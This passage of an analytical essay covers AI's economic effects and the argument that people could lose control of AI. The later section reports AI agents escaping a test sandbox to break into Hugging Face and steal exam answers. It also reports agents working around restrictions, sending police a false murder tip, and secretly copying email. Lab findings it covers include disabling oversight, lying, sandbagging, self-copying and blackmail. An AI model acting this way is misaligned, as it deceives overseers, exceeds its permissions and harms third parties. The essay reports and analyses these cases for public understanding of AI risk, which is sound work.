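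AI can also help the people governments watch. Complex Systems notes that AI is unusually good at writing the formal letter that makes a bank correct an error, and it could also draft appeals, requests for public records and complaints about the police. At DeepSeek's prices, a small newspaper could search a million released documents of 1,000 words each for about $200. Patel doubts that such uses will offset what governments gain from AI, because it multiplies the power people already have, and governments already control the police and the army.

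That seems right where officials can ignore a complaint, but less so where a court can make them answer. Anthropic obtained the Pentagon's internal memorandum because the law required the government to hand over its records once the company sued. AI could let many more people afford to bring such cases, though judges would then need help getting through them.

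## Economic growth, jobs and inequality

Economists mostly agree that AI will raise output, but they disagree about how much and about who will receive the gains. Inequality could grow between workers, if a translator's pay falls while a nurse's rises. It could grow between labour and capital, if less of national income goes to wages and more to the owners of data centres, robots and shares. It could also grow between countries, if AI makes rich economies richer and takes work away from poor ones. One kind of inequality can grow without the others. If AI doubled every American's income and nobody else's, the gap between countries would widen while inequality within the United States stayed the same.

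### A task model of wages

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine can take over. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes two opposing effects. AI can replace people in the tasks it automates, but it can also make people more productive, which increases the demand for their labour.

Suppose a plumbing repair takes an hour at a desk (diagnosing the fault, quoting a price, ordering parts) and an hour on the pipes, and customers pay $50 for it. A worker who does both parts completes four repairs in an eight-hour day, and if employers compete for workers, the wage is $25 an hour. Then software takes over the desk work for $5 a repair. The worker now completes eight repairs a day, each bringing in $45 after the software cost, so the wage can rise to $45 an hour.

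Next, suppose a robot can do the pipework for $10 a repair. No employer will pay a person more than $10 for an hour of work that a robot can do. The number of workers also no longer limits the number of repairs, so competition pushes the price of a repair down to the machines' cost of $15.

| | People do both tasks | Software does the desk work | Machines can do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a repair | $50 | $50 | $15 |
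| Highest hourly wage | $25 | $45 | $10 |
| Pay for an eight-hour day | $200 | $360 | $80 |
| Repairs a day's pay buys after $60 of rent | 2.8 | 6 | 1.3 |

The rent causes the difference in the last column. Without rent, $80 would buy 5.3 repairs, more than the four that $200 bought at the start, because prices have fallen further than wages. But robots do not make land cheaper. If the cost of the robot's work later falls to $5, a day's pay falls to $40 and no longer covers the rent.

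People could still find work in that world, but at a wage no higher than the cost of the machine that could replace them. They might earn more in jobs where customers want a human being, which ESPAI's definition of HLMI leaves out.

The rise to $45 is not guaranteed either. It depends on customers wanting twice as many repairs at the same price. If they want no more than before, employers need only half the workers. It also depends on competition between software companies, because a single supplier could charge $25 a repair and take the whole gain, leaving the wage at $25. And if clerks do the desk work while fitters do the pipes, the software raises the fitters' pay but cuts the value of a clerk's hour to $5.

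### LEAP's forecasts for rich and poor countries

In LEAP's tenth round, experts forecast how fast economies will be growing in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. An economy growing by 5% a year doubles in about 14 years, rather than 35 at 2%. The median expert also gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

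The median expert expects emerging and developing economies to grow by close to 6% a year if AI progresses rapidly. That is faster than their 4.4% growth in 2025, but about the same as their average in the 2000s.

Poorer economies would therefore still catch up, but more slowly. If poorer economies grow by 4.4% a year and richer ones by 2%, the ratio of richer to poorer economies' output halves in 30 years. At 6% and 5%, it takes 73 years. These figures are for total output. Since populations grow faster in poorer countries, incomes per person would converge even more slowly, if at all.

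Panelists gave two main reasons for the gap. Some argued that AI would close off the usual route out of poverty, in which people move from low-productivity work to more productive jobs. Others expected AI and robotics to bring manufacturing back to rich countries. The task model shows how this could happen. A factory in a poor country may win orders because its workers cost $3 an hour, while workers near the customers cost $25. Once a robot can do an hour's work for $2 anywhere, the low wage is no longer an advantage, and the owner could save on shipping by moving production near the customers. The argument is weaker for services that a poor country lacks and could import cheaply as software, such as expert medical or legal advice.

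The panelists expect this wealth to make little difference to how people rate their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025. Most groups' median forecasts for 2040 are around 5.5 to 5.6 however fast AI advances, and no median in any scenario is above 6.1. Panelists pointed out that the average hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic or the recent inflation. Some thought that few people would share in the wealth, or that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose". The stability of the average is good evidence about shocks of that size, but it is little evidence about the loss of most paid work, because those shocks lasted a few years and left most people's working lives intact.

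People can also value AI highly without rating their lives any better. The median expert expects the average American chatbot user to want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 under rapid progress. A minority of heavy users pulls these averages up. GDP excludes most of this value because it counts only what users pay.

### What economists expect

LEAP's panel includes many people who work on AI, whereas *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) focuses on economists. The Forecasting Research Institute conducted the study with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers asked 69 economists, 52 staff of AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The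 survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour.

Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of famous names, such as Nobel laureates. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and continent lowered the growth forecasts slightly and made the forecasts of people leaving the workforce more extreme.

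Respondents considered three scenarios for 2030 much like LEAP's. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The average economist gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Those answers are already old, and judging by METR's latest time horizons, AI has probably passed the slow scenario's level of software ability four years early.

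Taking all the scenarios together, the median economist expects growth of 2.5% a year in both 2030 and 2050, hardly more than the recent 2.4%. Under rapid progress the figures are 3.3% and 3.5%. The richest tenth of households, who owned 71% of US wealth in 2023, would own 75% in 2050 overall and 80% under rapid progress, the highest share since the late 1930s. Other forecasts for 2050 cover all three scenarios:

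| Median economist's forecast for 2050 | Latest figure | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in labour productivity | 1.9% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

An unemployment rate of 6% is well below the 10–20% that Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 could come within five years, but it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Economists expect the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 under rapid progress, and to 59.2% under slow progress. The 4.2-point difference between the two scenarios is about 11 million people. Karger and colleagues count this difference as lost jobs, though some of these people may retire early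 because they can afford to.

Workers as a group still gain in these forecasts. Karger and colleagues calculate that the growth rates imply an economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 under rapid progress and $43.7 trillion in the forecast that combines all the scenarios. Workers would receive 45% of output under rapid progress, or $24.6 trillion, compared with half of output in the combined forecast, or $21.9 trillion. That is 13% more in total and about a fifth more per worker, since fewer people would be working. The owners of capital would get 38% more. This resembles the middle column of the plumbing example, where much of the gain goes to whoever owns the software.

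The economists' forecasts for occupations also fit that picture, with work moving to tasks that machines don't do. If progress is rapid, they expect care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the workforce to 57% by 2050, and skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from 13% to 8%.

In the rapid-progress scenario, respondents from AI companies and policy organisations forecast growth of 5.3% in 2050, close to the LEAP experts' figure, but they put workers' share of output at 40% and median household income at $95,000, lower than the economists do. All these forecasts are uncertain. The median economist's range for growth in that scenario, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, is 1% to 7%. The economists' pooled answers give about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults will work or look for work.

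Of the economists surveyed, 72% supported retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for people who lose their jobs to AI. More generous unemployment insurance had 62% support, and a large federal programme of AI research and infrastructure had 56%. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month, which the economists expected to draw people out of the workforce, had 37% support, and a guaranteed federal job had 14%. Among the public, 48% supported the basic income and 57% supported the job guarantee.

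Retraining makes sense when people can move into other tasks that still need humans. It would not help much if machines could do those tasks more cheaply too, and several economists wrote that retraining programmes might be overwhelmed if AI advanced quickly. The survey asked economists about their support for these programmes without specifying a scenario, and most of them think the rapid scenario is unlikely, so we cannot infer from their answers what they would want in a world with HLMI.

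### What has happened to young workers

Current data come from a much earlier stage of automation, and they conflict. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the US payroll company ADP and find no general loss of jobs to AI. However, employment among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen behind that of their peers by 19%, compared with 15% a year earlier. More experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, and the declines are largest in occupations where AI tends to do tasks instead of helping people with them.

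In France, permanent hiring of people in their twenties has fallen much further in occupations exposed to AI than in others, according to the figures behind Banque de France's *Generative AI* (8 October 2026), reported in Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found that the hiring rate for young people fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI than in jobs where AI could easily replace people, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

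| Country and age group | Measure, 2022 to 2026 | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22–25 | People employed | −11% | +10% |
| France, 21–29 | Permanent hires | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The American figure of 19% comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, which gives 0.81, or 19% less than 1. Nearly half of the gap therefore reflects growth in the less exposed jobs, and anything that helped those jobs would widen the gap even if AI did no harm.

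The studies conflict partly because they count different things. Hiring can drop sharply while employment hardly changes, because workers stay in their jobs when they see fewer openings. In exposed French jobs, the number of young people leaving permanent contracts fell by 23%. Suppose firms that employ 1,000 young people in such jobs used to hire 200 and lose 200 each year. If they now hire 143 and lose 154, employment shrinks by only 11 a year, or about 1%. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports another French result consistent with this. Of some 6,000 firms, about 600 said they used AI intensively, and their total employment did not differ significantly from that of the others.

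The countries also differ. French law makes permanent staff hard to dismiss, so firms adjust by hiring less. Canada has had US tariffs and large swings in immigration, which affect young people in every kind of job, and the Canadian study's age group includes teenagers in part-time work. Canadian hiring in coding-heavy jobs did fall, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had risen above 5% in 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, thinks firms may simply have hired too many people during the pandemic.

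The age pattern is uncertain too. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes an analysis of French job advertisements by the credit insurer Coface and a French observatory of threatened jobs. Vacancies grew 12.4% less for every extra ten points of exposure to AI. The shortfall was about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for entry-level jobs. If this is right, AI is not mainly a problem for young workers, and older workers look safe only because they already have jobs.

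None of these studies proves that AI is responsible. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the 16% gap in an earlier version of the American result was probably not an early effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply to sceptics that the gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked and remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for remote work. But they report that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before people used generative AI widely, and that ADP's records show larger gaps than national surveys do. The Banque de France measured firms' use of AI only in early 2026, long after hiring had started to fall. In Denmark, researchers cited by Karger and colleagues found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI.

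Even a clear result would be of little use in predicting the effects of human-level AI, because it would describe a labour market in which software does some desk tasks. The task model predicts different wages once machines can do everything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people have lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice. AI that could also learn from practice would threaten both groups. For the same reason, the lack of a clear effect in Canada offers little reassurance about human-level AI.

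### Slow growth or an explosion

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the sceptical end of the debate, estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. A powerful technology can add so little if it cuts costs in only a small part of the economy. For example, if AI cuts costs by 14% in tasks that account for 5% of the economy, output from the same resources rises by 0.7%, or 0.07% a year over a decade. The OECD assumes that AI will affect more of the economy, so its estimate is higher, at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for labour productivity.

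In the modest case, such gains also level off. Software that does the plumber's desk work for free doubles the plumber's output, but the hours spent on pipes then limit any further increase. As automated work gets cheaper, the remaining human work makes up a growing share of the total cost, so further progress in software matters less.

In today's economy, each additional machine adds less output than the last unless there are more people to work with it. The case for very fast growth is that this limit disappears if machines can do every task, including building and repairing machines, because their owners can then expand without hiring anyone. Suppose machines can produce new machines worth 30% of their own value each year, after wear and running costs. If the owners reinvest everything, output grows by 30% a year and doubles every 2.6 years. If they reinvest half, it doubles every five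 years. AI systems could also do research to improve the machines, which would speed up growth. In 2024, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds that, if AI can broadly replace human labour, growth will far exceed its historical rates by 2100.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether the economy will still need people for an important share of its tasks. The modest case could hold for current AI but fail for HLMI, which by definition leaves almost no such tasks. Even then, growth could be slowed by limits on energy, land, raw materials and planning permission, or by laws that require a human doctor or judge, though nobody knows by how much.

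No group in the economists' survey forecast growth near 30%, even under rapid progress. Economists most often said this was because firms take decades to adopt new technology, though they also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption explains their 2030 forecast well but their 2050 forecast less well, because by then machines in the rapid scenario will have surpassed people at most tasks for twenty years. That scenario still falls short of HLMI, which requires machines to surpass people at every task, so an economist can expect 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario and much more with HLMI.

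Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that the dispute is about AI rather than economics. The two views may be closer than they look, because the survey could record a disagreement about AI as one about economics. This would happen if, given the same scenario of rapid AI progress, one respondent assumed that people would still have to do a few tasks and another assumed that AI could do them all.

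The assumption that produces the fastest growth also lowers wages. In a model by the economist Anton Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains. Output growing at 18% a year increases tenfold in 14 years, and a 10% tax on it would then raise as much as the whole economy produces today. Governments could easily afford to support everyone, but only if people could still make the machines' owners pay the tax once they could no longer put pressure on them by striking.

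## The argument that people could lose control of AI

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems whose actions shape their future. The argument that this could happen has five premises: companies will build AI systems that match or exceed people at planning and acting; training may give some of them aims their makers did not intend; most aims give a system a reason to gain resources and avoid correction; people may fail to notice or act in time; and the result could be permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

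Loss of control differs from other AI dangers. In misuse, a person directs AI to do harm, such as designing a pathogen. In an accident, AI does harm by failing, but people can switch it off and repair it. In a deliberate handover, people choose to let AI make decisions and can reverse that choice. The categories can overlap, because someone could instruct an AI system to escape human control.

Control is harder to judge when a company's AI sets prices, orders stock and negotiates with suppliers. The directors could switch it off in a minute, but no employee remembers how to do the work, and the company would be bankrupt within a month. Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control includes cases where regaining it is "extremely costly", which would cover bankruptcy. But the company would also go bankrupt without electricity, and that doesn't mean the power station controls it. The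 directors depend on AI but still control it if they can change what it does without halting the work, either by giving it new instructions or by switching to another supplier's model. If it ignores instructions and they dare not switch it off, they have lost control in practice.

If a single company cannot operate without its AI, switching that AI off does little harm to anyone else, because competitors can take over the company's customers. But if every food distributor depended on AI in this way, switching it off would empty the shops, and a government might not dare to order it.

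### What AI agents did in 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, with reduced safeguards, in an environment OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet. The agents escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. About 1,200 agents cooperated to cheat and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and later called the incident a "warning shot", according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

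Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In October Anthropic disclosed less serious cases. In most of them Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and in one case it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

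None of these incidents was a loss of control in the sense used here, because people stopped the agents before they did major harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term more loosely. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that he said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, since the agents had also taken over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. The same article cites a British research centre that counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Some of the increase may come from more people reporting incidents, because the Hugging Face attack had just put them in the news.

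The agents' motives are hard to establish. Anthropic warns that a model's own explanations are not a reliable guide, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). In Russell's account of the OpenAI case, the company asked the agents to do well in an exam, and they stole the answers. They acquired access that nobody had given them because it was useful for the task, as the argument predicts, though on a small scale. There is no sign that they were trying to keep that access afterwards.

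### Systems that can plan and act

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the best-known statement of the argument. It concerns systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they accurately represent what gaining power would achieve. They need not be able to do everything HLMI could, so dangerous systems could arrive before HLMI.

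In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport objects that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. He considers the idea that models will close the gap by improving themselves a leftover of 1960s futurism. He may be right that size alone is not enough, but the argument that people could lose control of AI does not depend on how developers reach human-level AI, and progress has not stalled. By late November public models could complete some software tasks that take people 27 hours, and specialists had certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician produced with Claude.

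A better reason to doubt the argument is that an agent is less likely to complete a plan the more steps it has. If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of 20 steps, the whole plan has only a 12% chance of working (0.9²⁰). An agent can retry a failed step, but if the plan is against people's wishes, one failure may be enough to alert them.

### Aims that nobody intended

Developers want to reward good work in training, but they can only reward work that a grader accepts. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 hard questions. For each of the other 40, it can output either "I don't know" or a convincing made-up answer. Graders give a point for each answer that looks right, and they spot half of the made-up ones.

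| | Admits ignorance | Bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers that graders accept | 0 | 20 |
| Score | 60 | 80 |

Training strengthens whatever scores higher, so here it strengthens bluffing, although users get no more right answers than before. Deducting a point for each bluff that graders catch helps. If they catch half of the 40 bluffs, the model gains 20 points and loses 20, so bluffing no longer raises its score. But if the model becomes more convincing and graders catch only a quarter, it gains 30 and loses 10, so bluffing raises its score again. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar outcome, in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct but no better at answering correctly.

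Training can also fail when the reward is right. In another experiment they cite, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems and small errors. A machine that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have an unintended aim but be harmless. The argument works only if machines care so little about human disempowerment that they would accept it to achieve something else. Russell once imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. When Thorstad gave an older language model, GPT-4o, the same aim and suggested the same plan, the model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

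But a model's answer to a question about ethics is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, though they could presumably have explained why that was wrong. One bad habit can also lead to others. International Business Times UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on real programming tasks began to hide its aims, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

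Developers have corrected some behaviour of this kind. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced its models' blackmail attempts in test scenarios to online texts that portray AI as evil, and that the company says newer models no longer make such attempts. But corrections can have side effects. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had prepared, but never used, software for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The company suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. AI systems have therefore already shown unintended aims, but Thorstad is right that cheating in an exam is far less extreme than accepting the disempowerment of humanity.

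### Reasons to gain resources and avoid correction

A system for curing a disease and a system for making money would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its work if somebody switched it off. Nick Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for this pattern, in which the same intermediate aims help achieve very different final ones. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner argues that plans that avoid shutdown score higher under the vast majority of possible objectives. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose any of nine others. If the agent's aims rank the ten outcomes at random, shutdown will rank first only one time in ten.

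The aims a system acquires in training are not random, however, and developers can reward it for accepting correction. Thorstad adds that finding something useful does not mean pursuing it by every possible means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even fewer people would try to rule the world than would rob a bank.

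Carlsmith's argument requires only that some systems lack such scruples. If companies release 50 models over the years and each independently has a 2% chance of aims that favour seizing power, the chance that at least one has them is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The models would not be independent, since companies copy one another's methods, and if only one had such aims, the other 49 might help people stop it. The 2% figure is invented, and the example shows only that the argument can work even if nearly every model is safe.

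*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) called the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong but the empirical evidence weak, and found no convincing real-world example of an AI system seeking power. The evidence has changed somewhat since then. In the 2026 incidents, agents acquired access they should not have had, though only to complete a task.

### Noticing and acting in time

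Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal" technology, take some comfort from these incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), they point out that the agents' behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. If abilities grow gradually, people should get many such warnings before a disaster. OpenAI responded to the incidents by halting training of its latest models for two weeks in August and resuming under tighter controls, AFP reports in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*.

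Others draw the opposite lesson from how long detection took. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the attack, the earliest in late May, about seven weeks before it detected the activity. Anthropic took more than two months to find the false police tip, a delay the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

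The known incidents are also only the ones that somebody noticed. Nine discoveries could mean ten attempts if monitors catch 90% of them, or eighteen if they catch half. More capable agents would probably be harder to catch, so attempts could be increasing even if the number of discoveries stayed steady.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) argues that wiping out humanity would not be easy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards, but that this could change if governments built AI into decisions about using them. AI also depends on people to run power stations, make chips and replace broken machines, so until robots can do that work, a system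 that turned against humanity would soon stop running.

The loss of control could be permanent even if people survived. A system could keep people working for it by paying or deceiving them. Carlsmith compares an AI system with the wrong aims to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. The AI system might resist every attempt to remove it, and could become harder to remove as it gained resources.

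When asked for a detailed scenario, Russell replies that chimpanzees could not explain how humans might wipe them out. The analogy is a reason to be modest about predicting what a more intelligent opponent could do, but it is little evidence that the opponent would succeed. Carlsmith himself calls this kind of reasoning "far from airtight", because chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, and because people, unlike chimpanzees, can influence how the more intelligent newcomer turns out.

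### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control by handing so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back, even if the AI has no hidden aims and never rebels. Bengio and colleagues call this "passive" loss of control.

Suppose an insurer's AI decides claims, and a person checks each decision at a cost of $10. The checker finds one mistake in every 400 claims, and catching it saves $3,000 on average, or $7.50 per claim. Each check loses the company $2.50, so a competitor that drops the checks can charge less. If the AI improves and makes half as many mistakes, a check saves only $3.75. Every insurer has good reason to stop checking, and after ten years they may no longer employ anyone who knows how to decide a claim.

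Skills can fade within months. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after using it for several months. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when this took extra effort, so even a company that still employs people to check its AI's work may catch fewer mistakes than it expects.

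A government can require every insurer to pay for checks, as it already requires companies to pay for audits, so that none gains an advantage by dropping the checks. This is harder to do for armies and exporters, because their rivals are in other countries. Officials who rely on AI for advice may also be slow to see the problem.

People deliberately hand over decisions at each step along this route, so it is debatable whether the result counts as loss of control. Carlsmith worries about disempowerment "imposed" on people and excludes power they knowingly give up. The insurers' case lies in between, because each company chose its own step without anyone choosing the overall outcome. People might live well if the AI decided well, but they would have no remedy if it began to treat them badly.

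### What is established and what is disputed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, lists three conditions for an active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human oversight. The systems must have the necessary abilities, they must be inclined to use them in harmful ways, and people must deploy them with enough access to do damage. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

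Laboratory experiments have shown that some of these abilities exist in simple forms. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Some have scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code to new servers. Models also regularly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave outside it.

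But when the report came out in February, models failed at key steps of copying themselves in the real world, such as passing identity checks, and lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Anthropic's staff had similarly judged the risk that the company's mid-2025 models would contribute to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible" (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*).

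Part of this assessment is out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, but METR's latest figure is 3.6 months. The July attack also showed that agents can break out of a real company's test environment and act together for days. Earlier evidence of such behavior came only from simulations.

Experts still disagree about whether AI will ever have all the necessary abilities, whether it will be inclined to use them against people, and whether monitoring would catch it. Bengio and colleagues think there is too little evidence to tell whether today's behaviour would get worse, and nobody knows how to set a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

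### The sceptics' case

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, complains that people often discuss extinction without any quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. Her example, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, is the use of AI in nuclear operations, where an unreliable model could cause a catastrophic failure. The probability of extinction can't be estimated by repeated testing, as a valve's failure rate can, because nobody can test thousands of civilisations that have built superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given his own estimate of the danger, calls such numbers a "wild guess" in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

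Khlaaf is right about the numbers, but their absence does not show that the danger is small. In safety engineering, people who want to run a dangerous plant normally have to show that it is safe. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer who could not estimate the risk would have a reason to hold back. Her point is a stronger objection to using an exact probability of extinction to decide which dangers deserve money and attention.

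Narayanan and Kapoor offer a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet, technologies that changed the world but remained tools. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, and expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. Narayanan said in July 2026 that the effects of AI's abilities on the world, good and bad, will take decades because so many obstacles stand in the way (Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*). He and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

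Because of the incidents, they now say they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, trusted companies too much to take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. But they argue that known security methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and to put more effort into controls outside the model, such as monitoring and restricted access, because no training method will make every model trustworthy.

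This is strong advice whatever one thinks of superintelligence, and it addresses the premise that people may not notice or act in time. The comparison with electricity is less convincing. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from "impacts arrive gradually" that AI is like earlier technologies. Electricity took decades to spread, but unlike some AI systems, it could not search for ways around its safeguards. The July attack also did not depend on AI first spreading through the wider economy, because it began inside the company that had built the models.

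Some sceptics doubt the motives behind the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Los Angeles Times that the arguments are "sci-fi" and help laboratories recruit. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* cites a counterargument from an MIT Technology Review analysis that warning people a product might kill them is not an obvious way to market it. A company's motives affect how far to trust its unsupported claims, but they don't determine whether the argument's premises are true, and some of the people who defend those premises work at universities.

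Others, including Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, think the subject takes attention from harm that is already happening. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but recommends dealing with more urgent problems first, because researchers have limited resources. Reducing extreme risks and reducing present harm compete less than this suggests, since some measures do both. Better monitoring of agents, for instance, would protect a hospital from an ordinary malfunction as well as from a system that resists correction. The two aims still conflict when a government has to decide whether to delay useful products because of a danger that may never materialise.

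In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, does not expect evidence to settle the basic disputes before it is too late to change course. Narayanan and Kapoor expect small failures to come first and give people time to respond. They accept that this works only if companies change their behaviour after such failures, and say it is not yet clear whether the 2026 incidents will make companies do so.

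## How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe run from less than 0.01% to more than 99%. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the risk, and partly because they are estimating different events, with different deadlines and conditions.

| Event | Who estimated it | Deadline | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | Individual researchers | Often ten years, sometimes none | Usually unstated |
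| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | ESPAI respondents | None in the main version | None |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years in an AI-related catastrophe | LEAP's panel | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| AI causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | A panel surveyed by MIT | 2030 | With or without new safety measures |
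| One AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP's panel | 2050 | None |

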